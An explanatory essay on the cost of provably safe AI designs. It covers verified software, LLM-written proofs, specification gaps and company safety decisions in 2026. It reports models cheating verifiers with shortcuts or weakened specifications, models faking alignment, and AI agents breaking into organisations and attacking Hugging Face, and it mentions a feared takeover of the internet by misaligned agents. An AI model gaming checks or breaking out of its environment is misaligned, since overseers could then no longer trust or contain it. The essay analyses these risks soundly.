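DARPA, an American military research agency, tested whether verified software could withstand attack. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how DARPA's researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Professional hackers, called the Red Team, attacked the vehicles before the work began and after each phase. They had the source code, all the documents and six weeks for an attack. They could attack only from a distance, and the programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

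In the first attack, the Red Team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They disconnected the quadcopter from its operator in flight, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. Sixteen months later, researchers had replaced its software with about 80,000 lines of new code. They had proved that attackers could not exploit memory errors, and that the quadcopter would ignore any message without valid credentials and act on every valid message it received. The Red Team attacked the quadcopter again and failed to break in.

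The quadcopter had about ten times as much new code as seL4, but the proofs covered only a few properties, not everything the code should do. Much of the code was in Ivory, a programming language in which memory errors cannot occur, so the researchers didn't have to prove their absence for each program. The new quadcopter initially had a performance tax, with only about 80 per cent of the old one's ability to navigate between GPS positions.

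In the second phase, the researchers used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's main computer into two partitions. One contained the critical software, and the other ran Linux and an unverified program for the camera. The Red Team started with full control of the Linux partition. During a flight they destroyed the camera program, but they could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. The helicopter used the same arrangement, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

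This result is encouraging for designs that enclose untrusted AI, because a small verified component contained a hostile, unverified one. But the attackers were people with six weeks and no access to the hardware. An AI system better at finding weaknesses might attack an assumption they had no time or permission to test.

HACMS also showed that engineers don't have to verify everything. Fisher and colleagues recommended concentrating on the parts that protect the rest, such as kernels, compilers and encryption. They thought fully verifying all software was far beyond existing abilities, partly because so few people could do it. A 2006 study had estimated that fewer than 5,000 people worldwide were experts in formal methods.

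### How a language model writes a proof

Language models can now do much of this expert work. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, use the name "vericoding" for generating verified code from a formal specification. Their system works in a loop:

1. The model receives a specification and writes a program and a proof.
2. A script looks for attempts to cheat.
3. A verification tool checks the proof. If it accepts the proof, the task is finished.
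4. Otherwise the model receives the error messages and tries again. It has five attempts at most tasks.

The second step is necessary because verification languages let programmers leave gaps while they work. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands for a missing proof. In Verus, a verification tool for the programming language Rust, `assume(false)` makes the verifier accept a false statement, from which it can prove anything. The script rejects these shortcuts. A model could also change the specification to one that every program meets, so the system doesn't let the model edit it.

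A small program shows what the model has to find. The program reverses the digits of a number by repeatedly moving the last digit of `cur` to the end of `res`. For 427, the two variables change as follows:

| Step | `cur` | `res` |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 427 | 0 |
| 1 | 42 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 72 |
| 3 | 0 | 724 |

The proof needs an invariant that holds on every row. Here, the invariant is that reversing the digits still in `cur` and writing them after `res` gives the final answer. On the second row, 42 reversed is 24, and writing it after 7 gives 724. After finding this invariant, the model still has to handle negative numbers and results too large for the computer to store.

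*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 proved this program correct in about two minutes, with about 150 lines of Lean. The seL4 team averaged about 45 lines of proof per person per working day. The seL4 proof was in a different language and concerned a much harder program, but the difference in speed is still very large.

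### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

The success rates that ARIA cited, 82 per cent for Dafny, 44 per cent for Verus and 27 per cent for Lean, come from the vericoding benchmark. Bursuc and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model solved 67.5 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 30.9 per cent in Verus and 17.9 per cent in Lean. Most tasks required only a single function, and the solution was typically under 100 lines.

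Bursuc and colleagues suggest reasons for the differences. A proof in Verus has to rule out overflow, the error that defeated the drug pump's proof, while Dafny's whole numbers have no maximum size and so cannot overflow. In Dafny and Verus an automatic solver fills in much of the proof, while in Lean the model has to supply more of the steps. The models had also seen much more Lean code for mathematics than for program verification. The models were improving quickly, however. On an older Dafny benchmark where the program was already written, the best model's success rate rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent about a year later.

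By late 2026, models could solve nearly all the tasks in several benchmarks. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) introduces EasyProver, in which copies of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 divide a proof into parts and work on them in parallel. The table combines the paper's results with those of Serbanuta and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Earlier result | Result in October 2026 |
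|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 programs in Lean | 4.9% (2025, one attempt) | 100% resolved |
| NTP4VC | 600 theorems from industrial verification | 3.0% (eight attempts) | 99.5% resolved |
| VeriContest | 1,007 programs in Rust | 13.95% (one attempt, in Verus) | 100% proved, in Lean |
| AEGIS | 2,000 statements about programs translated from Rust | New benchmark | 52.7% proved |

"Resolved" means the system proved either the statement or its opposite. In NTP4VC, EasyProver proved 588 statements and refuted 9. *VERINA* (2025) also includes tasks in which models write specifications and programs, so the figures in the table cover only part of that benchmark. On the same 189 VERINA tasks, an earlier system from the company Harmonic proved 160 statements and refuted 23, so the benchmark's statement about its own program was false in about one task in eight.

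VeriContest gives the clearest cost figures. Its programs solve problems from programming competitions, and each has a specification. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems about the programs in 35 hours for $1,792. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. In a second run, the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first, and Opus proved the 179 that Luna could not. The recorded cost fell to $643, though the records omit some usage.

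The researchers work for the company that makes the verifier, so an independent replication would be valuable, but anyone with the files can check the proofs, which makes this result easier to trust than most companies' claims about their products. The rise from 13.95 to 100 per cent exaggerates the progress, because the earlier model had only one attempt and Opus could submit each proof up to 40 times. But Opus itself probably accounts for much of the gain, because it also proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs when tested under the benchmark's original Verus procedure.

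AEGIS was designed to be harder. It translates ordinary Rust programs into Lean, keeping all the details of fixed-size numbers, loops and possible failures. Given 30 minutes for each statement, EasyProver proved 84 per cent of those about unusual inputs, but only 31 per cent of those that set out in full what a program requires and guarantees. A language model wrote the statements, so some of the 943 that remained unproved may be false.

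### Larger systems

The benchmark programs are short and independent of one another, whereas seL4 was difficult to verify because it had many connected invariants. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 a theorem from the seL4 project. Both identified its source, but neither could use the project's specialised proof command correctly. The test used only one theorem, and both models are older than those that solved VeriContest.

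Length alone is no longer an obstacle to machine-written proofs. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), an AI system called Gauss wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean, as long as the original seL4 proof, to verify proofs about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. But Gauss had mathematical proofs to work from and, in 8 dimensions, a detailed plan prepared by people, while people usually haven't written an informal proof for a piece of software.

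The most striking example in software is lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, reports that Claude rewrote the library in Lean with minimal human guidance. The new version passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original:

decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x*.

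The first theorem covered data of up to 1 gigabyte, a limit Claude chose to make the proof easier. Lean (2026) shows a later version without the fixed limit. De Moura is Lean's chief architect, so he has an interest in the result. He doesn't say how much the work cost or how long it took. VeriContest gives precise costs but covers only small programs, so there is still no good figure for the cost of a large verified system written by AI.

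*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a later attack on lean-zip by another programmer, kirancodes. The programmer removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude would not know the code had been verified, then told Claude to look for weaknesses. Fuzzing tools ran the program 105 million times over about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find one in the software that runs all Lean programs, which the proofs assume is correct. A 156-byte file could trigger it. A similar file could also crash lean-zip's archive reader, which had no proofs, by making it request more memory than the computer had.

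Researchers also found errors in CompCert when they tested C compilers with random programs. The errors were in a part of CompCert that had not been verified and in its model of the hardware. After six processor-years of searching, the researchers had found none in the verified part. In both cases the proofs held, and the errors were in the code and assumptions around them.

Unverified code is becoming cheaper too, which makes the alignment tax harder to reduce. De Moura cites a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents in two weeks for less than $20,000, or about 20 cents a line. At that price, a program as long as seL4 would cost about $1,700. A developer who can get code this cheaply may be unwilling to pay several times as much for a proof, even if proofs cost far less than before. De Moura expects that AI will eventually produce verified software as easily as unverified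 software. VeriContest makes this plausible for small programs, but nobody had verified Anthropic's compiler.

### Specifications that allow the wrong program

A model that is good at proofs will also prove programs that meet a bad specification. Here is a sorting program in Dafny:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
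}
```

The line that begins with `ensures` is the specification. It requires the numbers in the output to be in ascending order. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list, which has no numbers out of order, so the proof succeeds.

The obvious repairs are also incomplete. If the specification requires the output to be as long as the input, a program can return a list of zeros. If it also requires the same numbers to appear in both lists, a program can turn [9, 5, 5] into [5, 9, 9]. The specification also has to require each number to appear equally often in both:

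```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A specification can also be impossible to violate. If it constrains the output only for lists with fewer than zero elements, every program meets it, because no such list exists.

The lean-zip theorem has a gap of this kind. It would still be true if `compress` and `decompress` both returned their input unchanged and so compressed nothing. The tests that lean-zip passed show that it does more than this, so the evidence that it is a useful compression program comes partly from tests, even though the theorem covers every input.

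Such gaps are common. Bursuc and colleagues examined a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poorly translated from another language. In VeriContest, the strongest of the ten models originally tested, GPT-5.5, wrote a correct program from an ordinary description 92 per cent of the time but a correct specification only 48 per cent of the time. If a newer model proved every theorem but wrote specifications no better, more than half of its proofs would show only that a program met an incorrect specification.

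Writing a proof sometimes exposes these mistakes. During the first part of its proof, the seL4 team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the detailed design. About half of these changes corrected errors in the design or its algorithms. But a proof attempt exposes an error only if the error makes the proof fail, and the error in the empty-list example does not.

A specification can therefore need tests too. VeriContest supplies two sets of examples, correct results that a specification must accept and altered results that it must reject. For the input [3, 1, 2], the first sorting specification would accept the correct result, [1, 2, 3], but also [1, 2], which would reveal the missing requirement. Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate every specification in their own tool's language, and they could test only 658 of the 1,007. AI agents reviewed some or all of the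 rest, depending on why the tests had not worked. The agents found no errors, but their review does not prove that the specifications are correct.

De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For sorting, this program could try every order of the list until it found one in which the numbers ascend. An AI system would then write a fast program and prove that the two programs always give the same result. This works well when a simple method exists, as it does for sorting and compression, but there is no simple program that defines correct behaviour for a hospital's booking system.

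Libraries need specifications for how other programs will use them. To test a library, engineers often write a harness, a short program that calls the library's functions in a fixed order, such as opening a file, writing to it and closing it. Some AI systems turn existing harnesses into specifications. *Pre-QED* (2026) points out that a proof based on such a specification covers only that order of calls, so it could miss an error that occurs when a program closes the file twice. The paper proposes using AI to work out all the permitted orders from the code and its documentation. A person would still have to decide whether the documentation describes what the library should do.

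Shuvendu Lahiri, a computer scientist who works on program verification, uses the term "intent formalisation" for the general problem of turning what a user wants into a specification that a computer can check. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that the gap between what people intend and what they specify is now the main obstacle to reliable AI-written code. It reports early experiments in which language models wrote specifications and automatic measures judged their quality at least as well as experts did. Programmers also did better on benchmark problems when a system helped them clarify their intentions. For the sorting program, such a system might ask whether [5, 5] should become [5, 5] or [5]. A user can answer without knowing formal notation, and each answer rules out some of the wrong programs.

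The paper concedes that most of this work is at an early stage. Researchers have tried it mainly on benchmark problems, and they don't yet know which questions are worth a user's time. Specifying a change to existing software is also hard, because the specification has to describe both what should change and what should stay the same. seL4's abstract specification took about four person-months to write, compared with 20 person-years for the proof. If AI does nearly all of the proof, writing the specification could go from a small part of the effort to the largest.

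### The network that writes the proofs

The proof of lean-zip applies to a compression program and does not restrict what Claude, which wrote it, does elsewhere. A developer could run only programs that come with an accepted proof, but that protects people from the programs, not from the model's advice or other actions. To prove something about the model itself, researchers have to verify its neural network directly.

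Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 international competition for such tools had 25 sets of tasks. The smaller networks included the 300-neuron networks of ACAS Xu, an experimental system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, was among the largest. The tools had at most six hours for each set of tasks, on a rented computer with no more than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. A tool entered for a large network did not necessarily solve every task, and the tasks concern limited properties, such as local robustness.

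Even the successful results are less secure than a proof in Lean. If a tool reports that a property is false, it has to produce an input that violates the property, which the organisers can check. The rules don't require a proof certificate when a tool reports that the property is true. The organisers reject that result only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, in which case the first tool loses 150 points instead of earning the 10 for a correct answer. The penalty discourages incorrect results, but users still have to trust the verification tool, which is much more complicated than a small proof checker.

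Language models are far larger. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, nearly 1,300 times as many as VGG-16. Just storing them at two bytes each would take 350 gigabytes, about 15 times the graphics memory available in the competition.

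## Whether the safer designs are worth their cost

A safer design can be worth its alignment tax to society and still lose money for the company that builds it, because the company would bear only part of the harm the design prevents. In 2026, OpenAI shelved a model and Anthropic postponed training one for safety reasons. But Anthropic's delay was about six weeks, and a provably safe general-purpose system, if anyone could build it, might lag behind competing systems by a year or more.

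### The eight cases compared

| Case | Guarantee | Relative to what | Largest scale shown | Form of the tax | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's open agency | No proof, but independent checks make failures less likely | Components that fail independently | Multi-agent systems that follow the model in part | Several times the computing, and waits for approval | The organisation running the project |
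| Open Agency Architecture | A bound on the probability of catastrophe | A credal set of world models | None | A vast modelling project and a pause of at least a year | Governments and participating AI companies |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | A quantitative bound, strong or weak | An explicit world model | Controllers for well-understood machines | Expert modelling, and useful actions that the verifier blocks | Developers and their customers |
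| Safeguarded AI | A limit on the harm an AI controller adds | A model of one task's surroundings | Early projects on power grids and supply chains | Research spending, then narrower use of AI | British taxpayers so far |
| DreamCoder | The program reproduces its examples | Typically 5 to 15 examples | Eight domains of small tasks | Days of search, and weak results on messy data | The developer |
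| Programs for ARC puzzles | The program reproduces the demonstrations | Typically two to six demonstrations | About 98% of 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks | Perhaps twice the computing per answer | Whoever buys the answers |
| World models as code | The code fits the recorded events | The recordings | A 4,000-line model of one Atari game | Review of the code and a search for missing rules | The developer, and anyone a missing rule harms |
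| Verified software | The program meets its specification on every run | A model of the computer | A kernel proved by people and a compression library proved by AI | 230% extra labour for seL4, but a dollar or two for a short AI proof | Research funders and software companies |

Researchers have good cost figures for verified software and rough ones for programs that solve ARC puzzles, but these methods mainly prevent bugs and wrong answers. Dalrymple designed the Open Agency Architecture (OAA) to prevent a global catastrophe, but nobody has built enough of it to measure its cost or how much risk it would remove.

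Who pays also matters. Public agencies funded HACMS and Safeguarded AI, so no company lost customers because of them. A company that put a gatekeeper around its main product could lose customers to a rival whose system refused fewer requests.

### When a tax is worth paying

Let *V* be the value of the best unsafe system, *t* the tax as a fraction of that value, Δ*p* the reduction in the probability of a catastrophe, and *L* the loss the catastrophe would cause. Society gains from the safer design if

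*t* × *V* < Δ*p* × *L*.

A developer that would bear only a fraction *s* of the loss gains if

*t* × *V* < *s* × Δ*p* × *L*.

Suppose the best unsafe system would produce $100 billion of value and a safer design would produce 20 per cent less, making the alignment tax $20 billion. If the safer design reduces the probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, it prevents an expected loss of $50 billion, so society gains $30 billion overall. A developer that would bear a tenth of the loss would gain only $5 billion from the lower risk, so it would refuse any tax above 5 per cent, although society should accept one of up to 50 per cent.

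A tenth of the loss is a realistic share for a very large company to bear. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put Anthropic's market value at around $1.3 trillion shortly after its shares began trading in November 2026. If a $10 trillion catastrophe destroyed the company, its shareholders would bear 13 per cent of the loss and other people would bear the rest. Lawsuits could not shift much more of the loss to the company, because a court cannot collect more than the company and its insurers have. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that liability is necessary but cannot ensure safety by itself.

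The reduction in risk is the hardest number to estimate, and a proof supplies only part of the estimate. Suppose experts put the risk from an unverified system at 1 per cent. A verifier proves that the safer design's risk is at most 0.1 per cent relative to the world model, and the experts put the chance that the model omits something that could cause the catastrophe at 0.4 per cent. The total risk is then at most 0.5 per cent, which gives the 0.5-point reduction in the example. If the chance of an omission is 0.7 per cent, the reduction falls to 0.2 points and the design only breaks even. Even a perfect proof would then add only 0.1 points to the reduction, so improving the world model would be a better investment.

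A tax can also pay for itself by preventing smaller disasters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could infect vast numbers of computers and take over the internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If such an attack caused $500 billion in damage, the $20 billion tax would break even if the safer design lowered the probability of the attack by 4 percentage points. Amodei gave no probability, but if it were 10 per cent, the design would have to lower it to 6 per cent.

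### Converting a tax into delay

Researchers often measure an AI system's ability by its reach, the length of task it can complete, in hours of skilled human work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that this length doubles roughly every four months. If a safer design has a fraction *r* of the best system's reach, its lag is

4 months × log₂(1/*r*).

A safer design with half the reach of the best unsafe system is four months behind, and one with an eighth of the reach is a year behind. For example, if the unsafe system can complete 16-hour tasks, a design with an eighth of its reach can complete 2-hour tasks and needs three doublings to catch up. The one-eighth figure is only an illustration, since nobody has built a provably safe general-purpose system to measure.

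The formula also converts a delay into lost reach. A developer that falls six weeks behind has about a fifth less reach than it otherwise would. The loss is larger when the field moves faster. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping to develop them. If the doubling time fell to two months, a six-week delay would reduce a system's reach by nearly two-fifths.

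An alignment tax that slows every new version does more damage than a single delay. Suppose verification takes so much work that the capability of a careful developer's AI doubles every five months, while its rival's doubles every four. The careful developer's AI would be about two-thirds as capable as its rival's after one year, and one-eighth as capable after five. The gap could grow even faster, because a developer with weaker AI gets less help from it in building the next version.

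These calculations apply to general-purpose systems. A power grid controller has to run the grid well, but its operators gain little if it can also complete longer programming tasks, so a verified controller might have no lag that matters to them. Society can also tolerate a lag more easily than a company can. People who used year-old AI would still get the benefits it offered a year earlier, but a company that sold it could lose most of its customers.

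### Reasons to scale up the designs

Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers could reuse a world model and a safety specification for many AI systems, which would spread the cost and give them less reason to avoid safety measures. If a model of a power grid costs $50 million and each proof costs $1 million, the first verified controller costs $51 million, but the average over 50 controllers is $2 million. Ordinary alignment also becomes cheaper with reuse, as OpenAI found with its early models, which makes this advantage smaller. Reusing the model also means that any danger it omits will be missing from all 50 proofs.

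AI has already reduced the work needed to produce proofs. In defending GS AI, Ammann pointed out that success rates on miniF2F, a collection of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year, and models have improved greatly since. How much more work AI can save depends on how much people have to do besides the proofs. If AI had done all the proofs for seL4, it would have eliminated about 98 per cent of the work on the specification and the proof. For a hospital or a power grid, the world model might take half the work, so automating the proofs would only halve the total.

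Regulation could remove the competitive disadvantage created by the alignment tax. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei called in June 2026 for the most advanced models to be rigorously tested and audited, as cars, aeroplanes and drugs are, and for governments to block or reverse the release of any model that failed. Under such rules, safe systems would compete only with other approved systems, because unsafe ones would be illegal to sell, however capable they were.

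Regulators might ask for a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. A developer could include a proof as evidence, and the proof would help most if the standard were very strict. In December 2025, Stuart Russell said that companies need to make AI systems "millions of times safer" to reach the level of risk people accept from sources such as nuclear reactors, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. To show by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system fails less than once in a million runs, a developer needs about three million independent runs without a failure. A proof might cost less than that much testing. But if regulators accepted a few thousand tests,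 a developer would have little reason to pay for a proof.

Proofs could also help rivals agree to slow down. Suppose two companies each promise to limit the computing they use to train a model. Ammann suggests using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each company could then prove that it had kept its promise without disclosing what it had trained. The alternative is to give outsiders access, and thezvi writes that AI companies have not given independent evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. "This training run stayed below the limit" is also far easier to formalise than "this model is safe", so proofs could support such an agreement well before they could certify a powerful model, provided that the parties trusted the hardware that measured the computing.

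Low investment may explain some of the gap between these designs and mainstream AI. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, roughly a thousandth of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it sold shares to the public. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that private laboratories are unlikely to accept a high alignment tax because they fear falling behind, and that well-resourced public projects might be better placed to accept one. This is a good reason to fund larger experiments, but it doesn't show that they would succeed, and ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning phase even though it had the money.

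Methods with a high alignment tax may be most useful because they fail for different reasons than methods with a low one. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make a technique fail. Training on human ratings, now standard, has a low tax but is vulnerable to five of them. For example, it can fail if a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned, or if people cannot judge work that exceeds their own abilities. Bengio's Scientist AI avoids both problems in their analysis, because it has no goals to conceal and does not depend on human ratings. Its main weakness is the tax, because a safe system cannot protect anyone if developers choose something else. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments.

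The break-even rule shows how much this independence is worth. Suppose ordinary alignment has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a way that causes the $10 trillion loss. A gatekeeper that misses a tenth of these failures removes 0.9 percentage points of risk, worth $90 billion. If it misses four-fifths of them, perhaps because the people who wrote its specification overlooked the same dangers as the people who trained the model, it removes only 0.2 points, worth $20 billion. To justify an expensive gatekeeper, a developer therefore needs evidence of which failures it catches that cheaper methods miss.

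### Reasons for doubt

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that can use more computation have tended to beat methods built on human knowledge. The history of ARC fits this pattern, since language models replaced hand-written grid transformations. Critics of provable safety conclude that hand-written specifications and world models will lose to general methods too.

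Ammann replies that Sutton's lesson is an argument against hard-coded rules and in favour of learning and search, which AI systems use when they help to write models and proofs. She is right about proofs, because a developer with more computing can search for longer and the checker rejects any mistakes. But a developer can't find out which outcomes people consider harmful, or discover a mechanism that no scientist has observed, just by adding computing. The lesson therefore applies most strongly to designs like the OAA, where people have to understand and approve a model of much of the world.

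Another objection is that the tax is pointless while unsafe rivals remain. Whether this is true depends on how the risks combine. Suppose five companies each add 0.5 points to the probability of a $10 trillion loss. If one adopts a safer design that removes its contribution, the total falls from about 2.5 to 2 per cent, and society avoids an expected loss of $50 billion. But if the danger is that a criminal could get instructions for making a virus from any of the five systems, four companies could adopt safer designs without reducing the risk. The benefit also disappears if the safer company's customers all move to a dangerous competitor.

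*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offers a partial answer to the problem of rivals. Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice once a few recruits have mentioned it. If so, a company can recover part of its alignment tax by attracting staff and customers, and also reduce the risks from other companies. However, the evidence is his own account, and thezvi objects that by racing towards more powerful AI, Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race. A practice that costs little is also much easier to copy than a design that delays a company by a year.

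Ordinary alignment might make the safer designs unnecessary. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an AI safety researcher, quit his job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative work. He told Transformer that language models learn to understand human values from human writing, and he expects developers to have many chances to correct their mistakes because AI improves smoothly. In January 2026 Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research made no further progress. Ryan Greenblatt has found that basic methods for supervising stronger models with weaker ones work better than he expected.

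Several researchers closest to this work are less confident. Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt expects many methods to stop working once they are. Later incidents, in the summer of 2026, are a further warning. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, most of them during security tests. Anthropic had to review 141,000 test runs to establish that Claude had broken into three organisations.

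Not all of these incidents require an expensive remedy. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that let its model reach the internet, and careful engineering might have prevented that error. A formally verified barrier around the test environment, like the one in the HACMS quadcopter, would give stronger protection. It would cost far less to develop than a proof about everything a model does, and would barely affect the model's performance.

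Even on a fairly optimistic view of ordinary alignment, a large alignment tax can be justified. If the remaining risk of the $10 trillion loss is 5 per cent, the $20 billion design breaks even if it removes one twenty-fifth of that risk. A more serious challenge is that a cheaper method might reduce the risk just as much. Dung and Mai suggest combining two techniques with moderate costs. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a model that only pretends to be aligned. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a neural network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. In their analysis, the combination covers every weakness except the danger that good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether debate works in practice. Even so, funders should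 compare a provably safe design with the best ordinary methods they could buy for the same money, rather than with an unprotected system.

### What AI companies paid for safety in 2026

In February 2026 Semafor reported that Anthropic had eased its safety policy. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under the new policy it would do so only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. This is what the break-even rule predicts for a company that expects its rivals to continue, since it would bear the whole cost of the pause and remove only part of the danger.

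OpenAI made larger sacrifices after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. It announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and in late September the Associated Press reported a further pause. According to KTVU, OpenAI decided on 28 September to halt the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. These decisions followed incidents that had already exposed the company to investigations and bad publicity, so it was bearing more of the harm itself than it would from a distant, hypothetical catastrophe. Its progress did not stop for long, and by 20 November ARC Prize was listing results for a newer model, GPT-6.2.

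In his September essay, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down because he thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. If reach doubles every four months, a company that waited alone would fall to an eighth of its rivals' reach after one year and a sixty-fourth after two. He therefore proposed that companies and governments coordinate, so that developers could gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who have access similar to an employee's and check whether a company keeps its safety promises.

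Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Governments were less willing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September, but the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary. It asks companies for internal controls and outside auditors but imposes no legal penalty on those that ignore it.

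Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had postponed the start of its next model's main training from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It also began requiring tightly restricted computer clusters for its most sensitive models. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making the next generation more capable, although it may use the model for safety research during that time. Scripps News adds that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, and quotes Amodei as saying that such setbacks have led to "costly delays".

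Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to WPXI. This is weak evidence that markets reward safety, because the same essay revealed that Claude was helping Anthropic replace other companies' software. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after investors noticed that passage.

By the lag calculation, Anthropic's six-week delay is equivalent to giving up about a fifth of a model's reach. Amodei called the delay substantial, since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A design with an eighth of the reach would put a company about a year behind, almost nine times as long. The events of 2026 therefore suggest that a leading company will accept a moderate tax when it worries about its own models and hopes others will follow, but they provide no evidence that it would accept a year's lag. None of these companies promised to prove that its models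 were safe. They put resources into better security, more alignment research and outside inspection, all of which are compatible with mainstream deep learning.

Amodei now wants laws that would impose safety requirements on every frontier company. His proposals include mandatory risk assessments and independent tests, and would let authorities stop the training or use of models that are too dangerous. He also suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would go further and ban superintelligent AI.

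If an American law imposed the waiting period on everyone, no American company would fall behind another because of it. But Amodei estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A single 90-day wait could use up a quarter to a half of that lead if developers made no other progress while they waited.
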